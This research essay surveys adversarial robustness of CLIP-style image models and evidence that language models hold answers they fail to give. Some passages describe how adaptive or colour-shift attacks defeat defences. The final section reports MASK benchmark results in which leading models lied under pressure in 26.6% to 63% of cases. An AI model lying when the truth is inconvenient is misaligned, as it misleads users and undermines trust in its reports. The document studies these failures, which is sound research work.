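CSR and ReACT-CLIP both score higher under the larger attack. Scores can't rise with attack size in a worst-case test, because an attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 4/255 can also choose any change of up to 1/255. ReACT-CLIP stays at about 60% at 16/255, where Malik and colleagues found that TTC fell to 5.5%. Enlarging an attack on plain CLIP evidently doesn't make it a harder test of these defences, and may make it easier to detect.

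CSR's 64.4% accuracy on attacked images is also higher than its 62.9% on clean ones. On photographs of aircraft, a smaller attack raised its accuracy from 22.7% to 31.2%. The extra correct answers must come from the attack itself. The attacker uses the true label to compute a perturbation that pushes the image away from the right class, so reversing the push recovers some information about that label. Nie and colleagues similarly suggest that attacked images contain hints about CLIP's decision boundaries. Some of the restored accuracy is therefore not evidence about what CLIP represents, and an attacker who knew about the defence would have no reason to leave such hints.

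Only Kim and Um report testing their own defence, MAC, against an attack designed for it. The attack runs MAC in full at every step and looks for a perturbation that makes MAC's final answer wrong. Accuracy fell from 45.2% to 17.5%. The 17.5% may overstate MAC's robustness, because the attack computes its gradients as though MAC returned the image unchanged, and so ignores how the counterattack responds to the perturbation. Kim and Um also found that without the small rotations, shifts and changes of scale, MAC's accuracy was only 6.0% against an attacker who didn't know about MAC. Most of MAC's benefit therefore depends on moving the perturbation slightly off the pixels it was computed for.

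An attacker may not need to know about a defence to get around it. CSR relies on attacks consisting mostly of fine detail, which blurring removes. When Nie and colleagues instead changed the colours of the whole image, CSR's accuracy was 3.7%, compared with 2.2% for undefended CLIP. Such colour changes fall outside the usual per-pixel limits. Within those limits, attacks that avoid fine detail are weaker. Nie and colleagues found that attacks confined to coarse patterns needed about 16/255 to do as much damage as ordinary ones did at 2/255.

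### Guarantees from averaging over noise

Averaging over noisy copies, as ReACT-CLIP does, can also give a guarantee that holds against every attacker. Randomised smoothing adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier gives the right answer on a noisy copy. A perturbation $\delta$ only shifts the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the two clouds overlap heavily, so $p$ can't change much.

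The worst case is a classifier whose errors all lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Even then, the probability of the right answer after the attack is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half, and the right answer keeps its majority, for every perturbation shorter than the certified radius

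$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, for example, the radius is 0.64, and a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves the right answer with at least 61% of the vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this result in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), and it holds however the attacker finds the perturbation. In practice one has to estimate $p$ from many noisy copies, which is slow and leaves a small, known chance of error. The proof doesn't cover ReACT-CLIP, which varies the noise with the image and moves the vector beyond the average.

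An ordinary classifier usually recognises very noisy images poorly, so $p$ is low and the guarantee is weak. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, solved this by cleaning each noisy copy with a pretrained diffusion model before passing it to a pretrained classifier. They retrained neither model. The combination had a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet for perturbations of length up to 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best result by any method.

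This is strong evidence that unmodified parts can produce real robustness, but only to very small perturbations. The certified limit is a perturbation of length 0.5. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image, that changes each value by only about a third of 1/255. Changing each value by 4/255 gives a perturbation of length 6.1, about twelve times the limit. The result also doesn't show that the classifier itself contained robust features, because much of what the classifier lacked came from the diffusion model, which had learned during pretraining to separate images from noise.

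Feature-space smoothing, a method from 2026, averages representations instead of answers. It guarantees a minimum similarity between the averaged representations of an image before and after an attack. The overlap argument shows why some such guarantee must exist. If every vector $g(x)$ has length 1 and $\bar g(x)$ is its average over noisy copies, then

$$\|\bar g(x+\delta)-\bar g(x)\|\ \le\ 4\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{2\sigma}\right)-2.$$

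For $\sigma=0.5$ and a perturbation of length 0.1, the average representation can move by at most 0.16. By the bound on readouts from Nern and colleagues, the perturbation cannot change the prediction if the nearest decision boundary is farther away than that. But the limit on how far the average can move holds for any encoder, including one that gives every image the same vector. Smoothing makes a representation stable but doesn't ensure that it still separates the classes, so its usefulness depends on how much class information the encoder can extract from noisy images.

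### What adversarial fine-tuning costs

The alternative is to fine-tune the pretrained encoder adversarially, with new perturbations computed against its current weights at each step. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains the encoder to match each perturbed image to the name of its class. FARE needs no labels. It trains the new encoder $f_\theta$ to give a perturbed image the vector that the original encoder $f_0$ gave the clean one:

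$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|^2\Big].$$

AdvFLYP, from 2026, instead applies CLIP's own pretraining objective to perturbed images and their texts.

Making CLIP robust takes very little training compared with building it. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced FARE, which trains on about 2.6 million images, counting repeats, in two passes through ImageNet. CLIP's pretraining used 12.8 billion, also counting repeats, in 32 passes through its data. Even if finding the perturbations means FARE needs about ten times as much computation per image, its total is only around 0.2% of that used in pretraining.

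Xing and colleagues retrained both methods on an even smaller collection, TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes. They tested these models and TTC on the same 16 datasets. For each limit on attack size, the table shows results for models trained against attacks of that size.

| Model | Clean images, trained at 1/255 | Attacked at 1/255 | Clean images, trained at 4/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
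|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.5% | 2.7% | 61.5% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuned on clean images only | 55.8% | 2.9% | 55.8% | 1.0% |
| TeCoA | 40.3% | 26.5% | 35.6% | 10.0% |
| FARE | 51.0% | 20.0% | 46.2% | 3.7% |

Fine-tuning CLIP on clean images lowered its accuracy on the other datasets by about 6 points without making it more robust. TeCoA lowered it by 21 points, so roughly 15 of those points come from training on attacked images rather than from training on a narrow collection. Some datasets had much larger losses, such as photographs of food, where clean accuracy fell from 83.9% to 30.0% with TeCoA. More training data and larger models don't prevent these losses. Nie and colleagues tested a large CLIP model fine-tuned on the full ImageNet, and its average clean accuracy fell from 69.8% to 49.9% with TeCoA and to 56.5% with FARE.

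TTC's scores of 39.2% and 20.6% are higher than any in the table, but the comparison is unfair because the attacks on TTC ignored the part of the system that produced its gains. The attacks on the fine-tuned models used those models' own weights, and the models had no other defence. When Deng and colleagues replaced the basic gradient attack with AutoAttack at 1/255, TeCoA's accuracy fell only from 26.4% to 23.3%, while TTC's fell from 39.2% to 6.9%. Malik and colleagues found a much higher 32.4% for TTC under AutoAttack, but they used fewer datasets and a different protocol, so it is still unsettled exactly how vulnerable TTC is to that attack.

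Published tests disagree widely on how well FARE, a fine-tuned version of CLIP, withstands attacks. A table published by Nie and colleagues in January 2026 seems to strongly favour fine-tuning. With attacks of up to 4/255, plain CLIP scored 0%, TTC scored 2.7% under a gradient attack and 0.3% under AutoAttack, and FARE scored about 46% under both. FARE's accuracy on clean images was only 48.0%, so the attacks lowered it by just two points. Xing and colleagues measured 0.7% for FARE on ImageNet at the same limit, and Malik and colleagues found an average of 0.9% across twelve datasets.

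Differences in training could explain part of this gap, since Nie and colleagues used a FARE model trained on ImageNet itself and a different version of CLIP. Those differences can't explain another of the paper's results, in which TeCoA classified 7.9% of aircraft correctly under attack but only 5.2% without one. An attack computed on TeCoA's own weights should not raise its accuracy. Most likely, the perturbations were computed on plain CLIP and then applied to the fine-tuned models' inputs. If so, the 46% measures how well attacks on CLIP transfer to FARE, not FARE's robust accuracy. The near-zero scores for TTC are more informative, because TTC runs on plain CLIP and failed even against attacks computed without accounting for it.

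### Does brief fine-tuning count as elicitation?

The argument for calling this retraining elicitation is based on how well the robustness transfers. Training with TeCoA on TinyImageNet raised CLIP's accuracy on attacked flower images from 1.1% to 21.9%. A model can't learn to distinguish 102 kinds of flower from TinyImageNet's 200 classes, so that knowledge must have come from CLIP's pretraining. FARE is an even clearer case because it trains the model only to match the original encoder's representations.

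But the original encoder did not represent attacked images in that way until training changed it. Xing and colleagues found that fine-tuning made the image vectors orders of magnitude less sensitive to random noise. Part of the new robustness was specific to the training images. TeCoA scored 48.6% under attack on TinyImageNet but averaged only 26.5% on the other datasets. By the definitions used for misleading cues, CLIP already contained the knowledge of the classes, but fine-tuning had to add most of the stability.

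That conclusion would change if fine-tuning worked mainly by selecting stable features the model already had and suppressing fragile ones. Suppressing fragile features would explain the loss of clean accuracy, since those features help with ordinary images, but damaging useful features while building new ones would explain it equally well. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could freeze the original encoder and train readouts on its intermediate layers against attacks that target the encoder and readout together. If those readouts came close to the fine-tuned model's robust accuracy, the stable features would have been there before fine-tuning.

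## Do language models hold correct answers that they fail to give?

A language model can answer a question incorrectly, then correctly when asked in a different way. Its readout is a list of scores, called logits, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The model turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token and repeats until the answer is complete. It may give a wrong answer because it never learned the fact, because it learned the fact but fails to retrieve it for this question, or because it outputs another answer despite scoring the correct one quite well. A probe of the model's activations is most useful when the answer is inside the model but the logits don't show it.

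### Early evidence from probes

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested the language model LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They paired the questions with true and false answers, ran the 5,918 pairs through the model, and trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head to tell the true answers from the false ones. The best probe classified 83.3% of held-out pairs correctly. They report that probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the answers the model wrote itself.

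The probe had the easier task, since it only had to judge a finished answer. The wording of TruthfulQA's answers also partly reveals whether they are true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses six features of an answer's text, such as its length and amount of hedging. Without seeing the questions, it distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. One reason is that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reports that a decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. Both tests used different sets of answers from Li and colleagues', so their figures can't be compared directly with the probe's 83.3%. But they show that a probe could do well on this benchmark with little information about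 the facts.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether answers that models had written themselves were correct. The probes used the representation at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For comparison, the researchers also tried to predict correctness from the logits of the answer's tokens, and from the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the best version of each method.

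| Model | Task | Probe | Logits | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Trivia | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Resolving pronouns | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mathematics | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Trivia | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Resolving pronouns | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mathematics | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.62 |

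The probes did best in every comparison, but a probe can predict errors without any information about the right answer. On the trivia questions, a probe applied to Mistral's representation at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, had an AUC of 0.76. At that point the probe could only predict which questions the model was likely to get wrong. The advantage over the logits also mostly disappeared when Orgad and colleagues tested a probe on a different kind of task from the one it was trained on.

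Orgad and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from using the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. This raised accuracy on all three tasks. Some of the gains were 30 to 40 points, on questions where the model usually gave a wrong answer or gave no answer much more often than the others. Those questions left a lot of room for improvement because the researchers had grouped them by how the model failed. For example, a majority vote always fails when the model gives the same wrong answer more than half the time. The probe hardly helped on questions that the model mostly answered correctly.

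### Ranking the answers to one question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a definition of knowledge that a general sense of difficulty can't satisfy. Take a question $q$ with a set $A$ of correct answers and a set $B$ of plausible wrong ones, and let $S(q,a)$ be any score for answer $a$ that uses information from the model. The model's knowledge according to that score is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

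$$K_q(S)=\frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}\mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a)>S(q,b)\big].$$

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use its activations. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every external one. Nobody can test every external score, so Gekhman and colleagues used three: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True), the probability the model gives to "correct" when asked to judge the answer. Their internal score was a linear probe.

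One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how Gemma-2-9B's scores ranked six possible answers.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
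| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

$K$ depends only on the order of the scores, and the probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so its $K$ is 1. But its highest score was 0.465, so it would have rejected every answer with a cutoff of 0.5.

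Gekhman and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, used another language model to mark them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The probe gave the highest $K$ for every model and type of question. Its $K$ was on average 40% higher than the best external score's (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). These are relative differences, so a rise in $K$ from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

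In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. This limits how much a probe can improve the model's answers, because it can only choose among the answers the model produces. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable answer. Adding the missing correct answers by hand raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%, because the probe often ranked those answers highest.

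The wording of the answers could also explain part of this result. The correct answers used to train the probe all matched the reference answer's wording, while the wrong ones came from very random sampling. The probe might have learned to prefer answers that look like reference answers, and the answers added by hand were reference answers. A classifier that uses only the answer's text would test this, but the main comparison doesn't include one. The probe was also trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores used no training.

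### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

Researchers can also look for unused knowledge without examining a model's internals, by testing whether the right prompt brings it out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, did this for 13 models, including commercial ones whose weights are private. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking two things, such as the band Oasis and the club where it played its first gig.

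They count a fact as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks that begin with the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact. In one, the model continues the passage, and in the other it answers a question placed at the end of it. They count a fact as known only if the model passes four questions without the passage, two for each half of the fact. The model attempts each task eight times and passes if more than half of its gradable responses are right. The encoding tasks never allow reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering), because the model might then work out a fact it had not stored.

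By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. Increasing model size improved encoding more than recall. Across Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion, while the share encoded but not recalled without reasoning rose as high as 40%.

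Rare facts were usually stored but hard to retrieve. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-visited fifth. Among encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Recall also fell when questions reversed the order of the Wikipedia text, from 82.9% of encoded facts to 74% for GPT-5. In multiple-choice tests, however, reversed questions were no harder than the others, so the models could recognise many answers that they could not produce. This counts against earlier research that often explained the weakness, known as the "reversal curse", as a failure to learn the connection in both directions.

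The two definitions exaggerate the gap between encoding and knowledge. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it answers all four questions correctly. If a model had an independent 85% chance of success on each task and question, it would appear to encode 98% of facts and know only 52%. Real results for the same fact are correlated, so the actual distortion is smaller. The definitions can't explain the whole gap, since GPT-5 still missed 17% of its encoded facts when only the questions in the original order counted. The leading passage may also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

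With those reservations, this is strong evidence of unused knowledge, because the correct answers come from the model's own readout. The only thing added is the passage, which doesn't contain the answer, whereas a probe trained on labelled answers could add information learned from the labels.

### How reasoning brings facts back

In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but did not recall directly, compared with no more than about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. If reasoning mainly helped the models guess better, the difference would probably be smaller.

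These questions need no chain of deductions, so it is not obvious why reasoning helps. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) investigated this by replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so part of the benefit comes from the extra computation the model does on the additional tokens. But the repeated sentence never helped as much as real reasoning, and on the first set it became less useful beyond about 2,000 tokens.

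The content of the reasoning explains most of the rest. The model tended to list facts related to the question, which made the answer easier to retrieve. When Gekhman and colleagues gave it a short list of those facts and switched reasoning off, most of the improvement remained, even though they had removed statements that gave away the answer. Invented facts in the reasoning, however, made a wrong final answer more likely. Models also don't use reasoning for recall as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that they recall facts better when told to think step by step, and that reinforcement learning can teach them to retrieve more of their stored knowledge.

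These results distinguish between answers stored in a model's weights and answers present in its activations. A fact that Calderon and colleagues call encoded is stored in the weights, but it may not be present in the activations that the model computes when it reads a particular question. Reasoning can then produce activations from which the answer is easy to read, even though a probe applied before the reasoning might have found nothing. If the probe would have found nothing, a new readout from those earlier activations would not help, but the model would not need to learn the fact either.

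### A model that always answers YES

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked where a correct answer gets lost. Their main model was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model with 0.6 billion weights. It read a list of premises and a proposed conclusion, then had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. The researchers made 600 problems by writing each of 30 logical structures in 20 subject areas. Each problem appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single change in meaning, such as a negation.

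In tests by Villuri and colleagues, the model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. It also answered YES to 503 more false conclusions generated with fixed rules. But a linear probe on its activations distinguished true conclusions from false ones with an AUC of 0.964, and the probe was tested only on logical structures that were not in the probe's training data.

So far this looks like a dramatic case of hidden knowledge. They then checked the logits. Let $h(x)$ be the model's final representation of problem $x$, and let $w_{\text{YES}}$ and $w_{\text{NO}}$ be the readout's weights for the two answers. The logit margin is

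$$m(x)=(w_{\text{YES}}-w_{\text{NO}})\cdot h(x).$$

If the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES whenever $m(x)$ is above zero. The margin alone distinguished true conclusions from false ones with an AUC of 0.887, without a probe or labelled examples. Most of the information had therefore reached the model's scores, but it didn't affect the answers, which were all YES because all 1,200 margins were positive. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

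A model can rank true conclusions above false ones and still answer no better than chance. Suppose two true conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two false ones have margins of 3 and 2. With a threshold of zero, the model answers YES to all four and gets half of them right. Raising the threshold to 3.5 makes all four answers correct without changing any margin.

### Repairing the answers with one number

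Villuri and colleagues did the same thing with the real margins. They replaced the rule $m(x)>0$ with $m(x)>\tau$ and chose $\tau$ using 29 of the 30 logical structures, then tested it on the remaining one. They repeated this for each structure in turn. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%, with a threshold of about 2.93.

They got the same 81.0% by setting the threshold at the median margin, which requires no labelled examples, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions are true. A model can't learn logic from a single number, so this is a very clear case of elicitation.

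Worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. With four solved problems placed before each question, the average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The examples reordered some of the problems, with a correlation of 0.79 between the old and new rankings, but the new ranking was hardly better than the old one. The AUC of the margin rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples mostly stopped the model from answering YES to everything, and did little to teach it how to check a conclusion.

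When the model wrote out its reasoning first, its accuracy was 90.2%, well above what a better threshold achieved. This suggests that reasoning improved the model's judgement of the conclusions as well as its threshold, which would fit the finding that extra computation helps models recall facts.

The offset also explained why results differed so much between prompts. Villuri and colleagues varied the wording, the answer words and their order across five models from three families. Across 90 of these combinations, accuracy fell as the average margin moved further from zero (rank correlation −0.93). A threshold fitted for one wording worked only partly for others, and it failed completely for some prompts that used arbitrary letters as answers. With one of these prompts, the 4-billion-weight model's margin ranked nearly every false conclusion above the true ones (AUC 0.03), which moving the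 threshold couldn't correct.

Larger models had much less to repair:

| Measurement | 0.6 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free response | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, choosing the higher of the two logits | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

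The largest model did worse than the middle one in free responses because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO, although its logits for the two words were fine. Scoring only the text would have made it look worse at logic than the smaller model.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Comparing the margin with a probe can distinguish three reasons for a model's uninformative answers:

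| Case | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Low | Low | Neither |

Real models can fall between these cases. Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated on the logic problems, but the probe scored about 0.08 higher than the margin, which suggests that a small part of the information was concealed. "Absent" is also too strong a word, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, and a model may still be able to work out the answer by reasoning.

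The logic problems have a weakness, because a false conclusion may sound implausible on its own. Even when the model had not seen the premises, a probe reached an AUC of 0.817, and 0.933 for conclusions made false by a negation. The probe did better with the premises, especially when the false conclusion kept the same words but swapped the roles of two things. For those conclusions, its AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

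Villuri and colleagues built a maze task to remove such clues altogether. An ant starts at a fixed point and makes a series of moves, and the model must classify a proposed final position as correct or incorrect. Each false position is the true endpoint of another path of the same length, so the coordinates alone don't reveal whether the position is correct. A probe that saw only the proposed position had an AUC of 0.500.

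The model again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was little to recover. For paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The harder version shows that the probe doesn't always find a hidden answer.

The easier version, with short paths, is better evidence of concealment than the logic problems. As a rough measure, the AUC of the small model's margin exceeded chance by 83% as much as the probe's did on the logic problems, but by only 43% as much on the short paths. The probe therefore added proportionally more on the task without surface clues, although the model was not good at that task by any measure.

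### What the wording gives away

Villuri and colleagues used the YES-or-NO format as a control, because a one-word answer has no style for a probe to pick up. They adopted it after testing models that wrote out their own conclusions. Probes on those models' activations seemed to predict which conclusions were correct, but a classifier given ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, did as well or better.

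When the researchers graded answers automatically by keyword, the text features had an AUC of 0.870 on new problems and the probes 0.856. When two strong language models graded the answers instead, using a strict standard, the text features reached 0.947 for the 4-billion-parameter model and the probe only 0.818. Combining the text features with the probe didn't help. The tested models often failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so many wrong answers were recognizable without checking the logic.

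The keyword marks had made the problem worse. They counted 15.7% of answers as correct, compared with 5.5% by the strict standard. Since they depended on the answer's wording, anything else that depended on the wording, including the model's activations, could predict them. This text baseline measures how much anyone could learn by reading the answer, whereas the control tasks in earlier probing research measure how much a probe can memorise.

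The finding doesn't show that Orgad and colleagues' probes relied on style. A name or a number leaves less room for telltale wording than a written conclusion does. But Orgad and colleagues compared their probes with the models' logits and self-assessments, and that comparison would not show whether the probes relied on the text.

### How much of the gap needs access to the internals?

On yes-or-no judgements, moderately large models seem to hold few correct answers that they fail to give. In models with 4 or 8 billion weights, the probe's AUC was only about 0.01 higher than the margin's. The 4-billion-weight model got 82 problems wrong, and the probe got 52 of those right. But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 93.2% for the model, which implies that the probe also got about 30 problems wrong that the model had answered correctly.

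We can't extend that conclusion to open questions. Villuri and colleagues used synthetic tasks in English and models with at most 8 billion weights, and they did not change the activations to test whether the answers would change too. The format also favours their explanation, because a choice between two words depends on a single threshold. A question about an author has thousands of possible answers, and no single number could put them in the right order.

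Gekhman and colleagues' 40% gap is therefore the best evidence that some factual knowledge is visible only inside a model. A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap, because adding the same amount to every answer's score would leave $K$ unchanged. But the size of the gap depends on how well one questions the model. P(True) beat the other external scores in every test, and it is the main reason that Llama's gap was only 14%. A better external score, or one fitted on the probe's training examples, might narrow the gap further. Calderon and colleagues' work on larger models also suggests that the method of questioning matters, because prompts and reasoning recovered many of the missing facts without access to activations.

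*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports another large gap between probes and models' own answers, this time about what a request requires. A model that can use tools has to recognise whether a request needs outside information, needs calculation or other processing, or asks for a change in the world, such as a booking; more than one may apply. Choo and colleagues used 1,600 labelled requests to train linear probes for these three properties on the activations of four models just before they responded. They also gave each model the definitions and four examples, and asked it to classify the requests in words. The table shows how often each method got all three properties right on 920 new requests.

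| Model | Probe | Best classifier using only the text | Model's own classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 86.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 59.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 86.0% | 69.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 54.4% |

The probes beat the models' own classifications by 25 to 38 points. But a classifier trained on the same examples and given only the words of the request accounts for 65% to 83% of that difference. The models may have had trouble applying unfamiliar definitions from four examples. Under one rule, for instance, "find a hotel" doesn't ask for a change in the world, even if the user means to book one.

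The probes seem to use more than obvious wording. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading phrases, they got all three properties right 58% to 62% of the time, compared with at most 39% for the text classifiers. But the main comparison has no logit baseline, so it doesn't show that the information is missing from the models' outputs. Each property is a choice between two labels, so the same margin test would be easy to run. Most of Llama's errors were about whether a request needed outside information, where the probe scored 97.3% and the model's own classification 78.8%. A bias towards one of the two labels could produce that gap even if the model's outputs contained the information.

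## Is a language model's internal sense of truth reliable in the worst case?

Language models contain some correct answers that they fail to give, but nearly all the evidence for this is averaged over questions that were not chosen to expose a model's weaknesses. In image models, readouts that looked stable under poorly targeted perturbations failed once an attacker targeted them directly. A language model held to the same standard should avoid false statements it had the means to avoid, even when someone is trying to elicit them.

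### Negligent falsehoods

In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, an essay about a research plan at OpenAI, Jacob Hilton defines a negligent falsehood as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have understood this. Hilton proposes a two-part standard for the claims an assistant makes without hedging. In ordinary use, 99.9% of them should not be negligent falsehoods. Also, 90% of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system should be unable to get a negligent falsehood out of it in ten back-and-forth messages. Hilton offers these numbers only as a rough indication.

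The ordinary-use part measures an average, while the part with determined questioners approximates a worst case. This second part is like robust accuracy, except that it limits the attacker's effort instead of the size of a perturbation. It is also more lenient, because it allows one researcher in ten to succeed and because ten messages typed by a person will miss failures that an automated search could find.

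A negligent falsehood counts as a failure of elicitation because of the words "could feasibly have understood" in its definition. If every source in a model's training data gives the same wrong birth year for a minor composer and the model repeats it, the statement is false but not negligent, and only new information would fix it. If the model gives the right year when asked plainly but the wrong one when a user insists on it, the model had the information and failed to use it. Avoiding negligence doesn't always require knowing the truth, either. A model that names the winner of an obscure local election is negligent if it could have recognised its answer as a guess and expressed doubt, even if it didn't know who won.

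Whether a particular falsehood is negligent is an empirical question, though, which the definition can't settle. The evidence might be the model's correct answer to a neutral question, or a signal in its activations that predicts the error. Hilton concedes that negligent falsehoods are more ambiguous than falsehoods in general, and suggests working on plausibly negligent ones even if some of the effort goes into new abilities, such as looking up sources. That ability makes it even less clear which falsehoods are negligent, because a model with a search engine could feasibly check many facts it doesn't contain.

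### Separating honesty from accuracy

One way to find negligent falsehoods is to compare what a model says under pressure with what it says without it. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, did this with more than 1,500 examples that people had written or checked:

1. Take a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020.
2. Ask the model about it neutrally three times. For yes-or-no propositions, ask two more questions that approach the matter indirectly. If the answers agree, treat them as the model's belief.
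3. Give the model a task in which the truth is inconvenient, such as drafting a press statement.
4. Count the response as a lie if it contradicts the belief, and count the belief as inaccurate if it contradicts the facts.

"Belief" here means only an answer the model gives consistently without pressure. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six forms of pressure. Two are prompts that give the model a reason to misstate either a well-known fact or a fact from its private instructions. The other four are requests to stand by an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation.

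Ten leading models of early 2025 lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. None was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, since models often avoided committing themselves. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87 across 27 models) but less honest (−0.60). The scoring may explain some of the drop in honesty. A model without a consistent belief can't be counted as lying, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models have consistent beliefs more often, so there are more cases in which they can be counted as lying. Still, the results give no evidence that scale alone makes models honest.

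Lies told when the model's belief is accurate are very good candidates for negligent falsehoods. The correct information came from the model's own output, without a probe. GPT-4o could also often identify its lies. When the pressure was removed and it was asked whether its last response had been honest, its answer matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of cases.

Some of a model's missing honesty is easy to recover. Telling the model to be honest in its system prompt raised the honesty score by 12.2 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 for Llama-2-13B. A single sentence like that adds no facts, so the gain comes from eliciting what the model already had. Training small add-on weights to push the activations towards those produced by honest prompts added 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively. The models still told many lies with either method.

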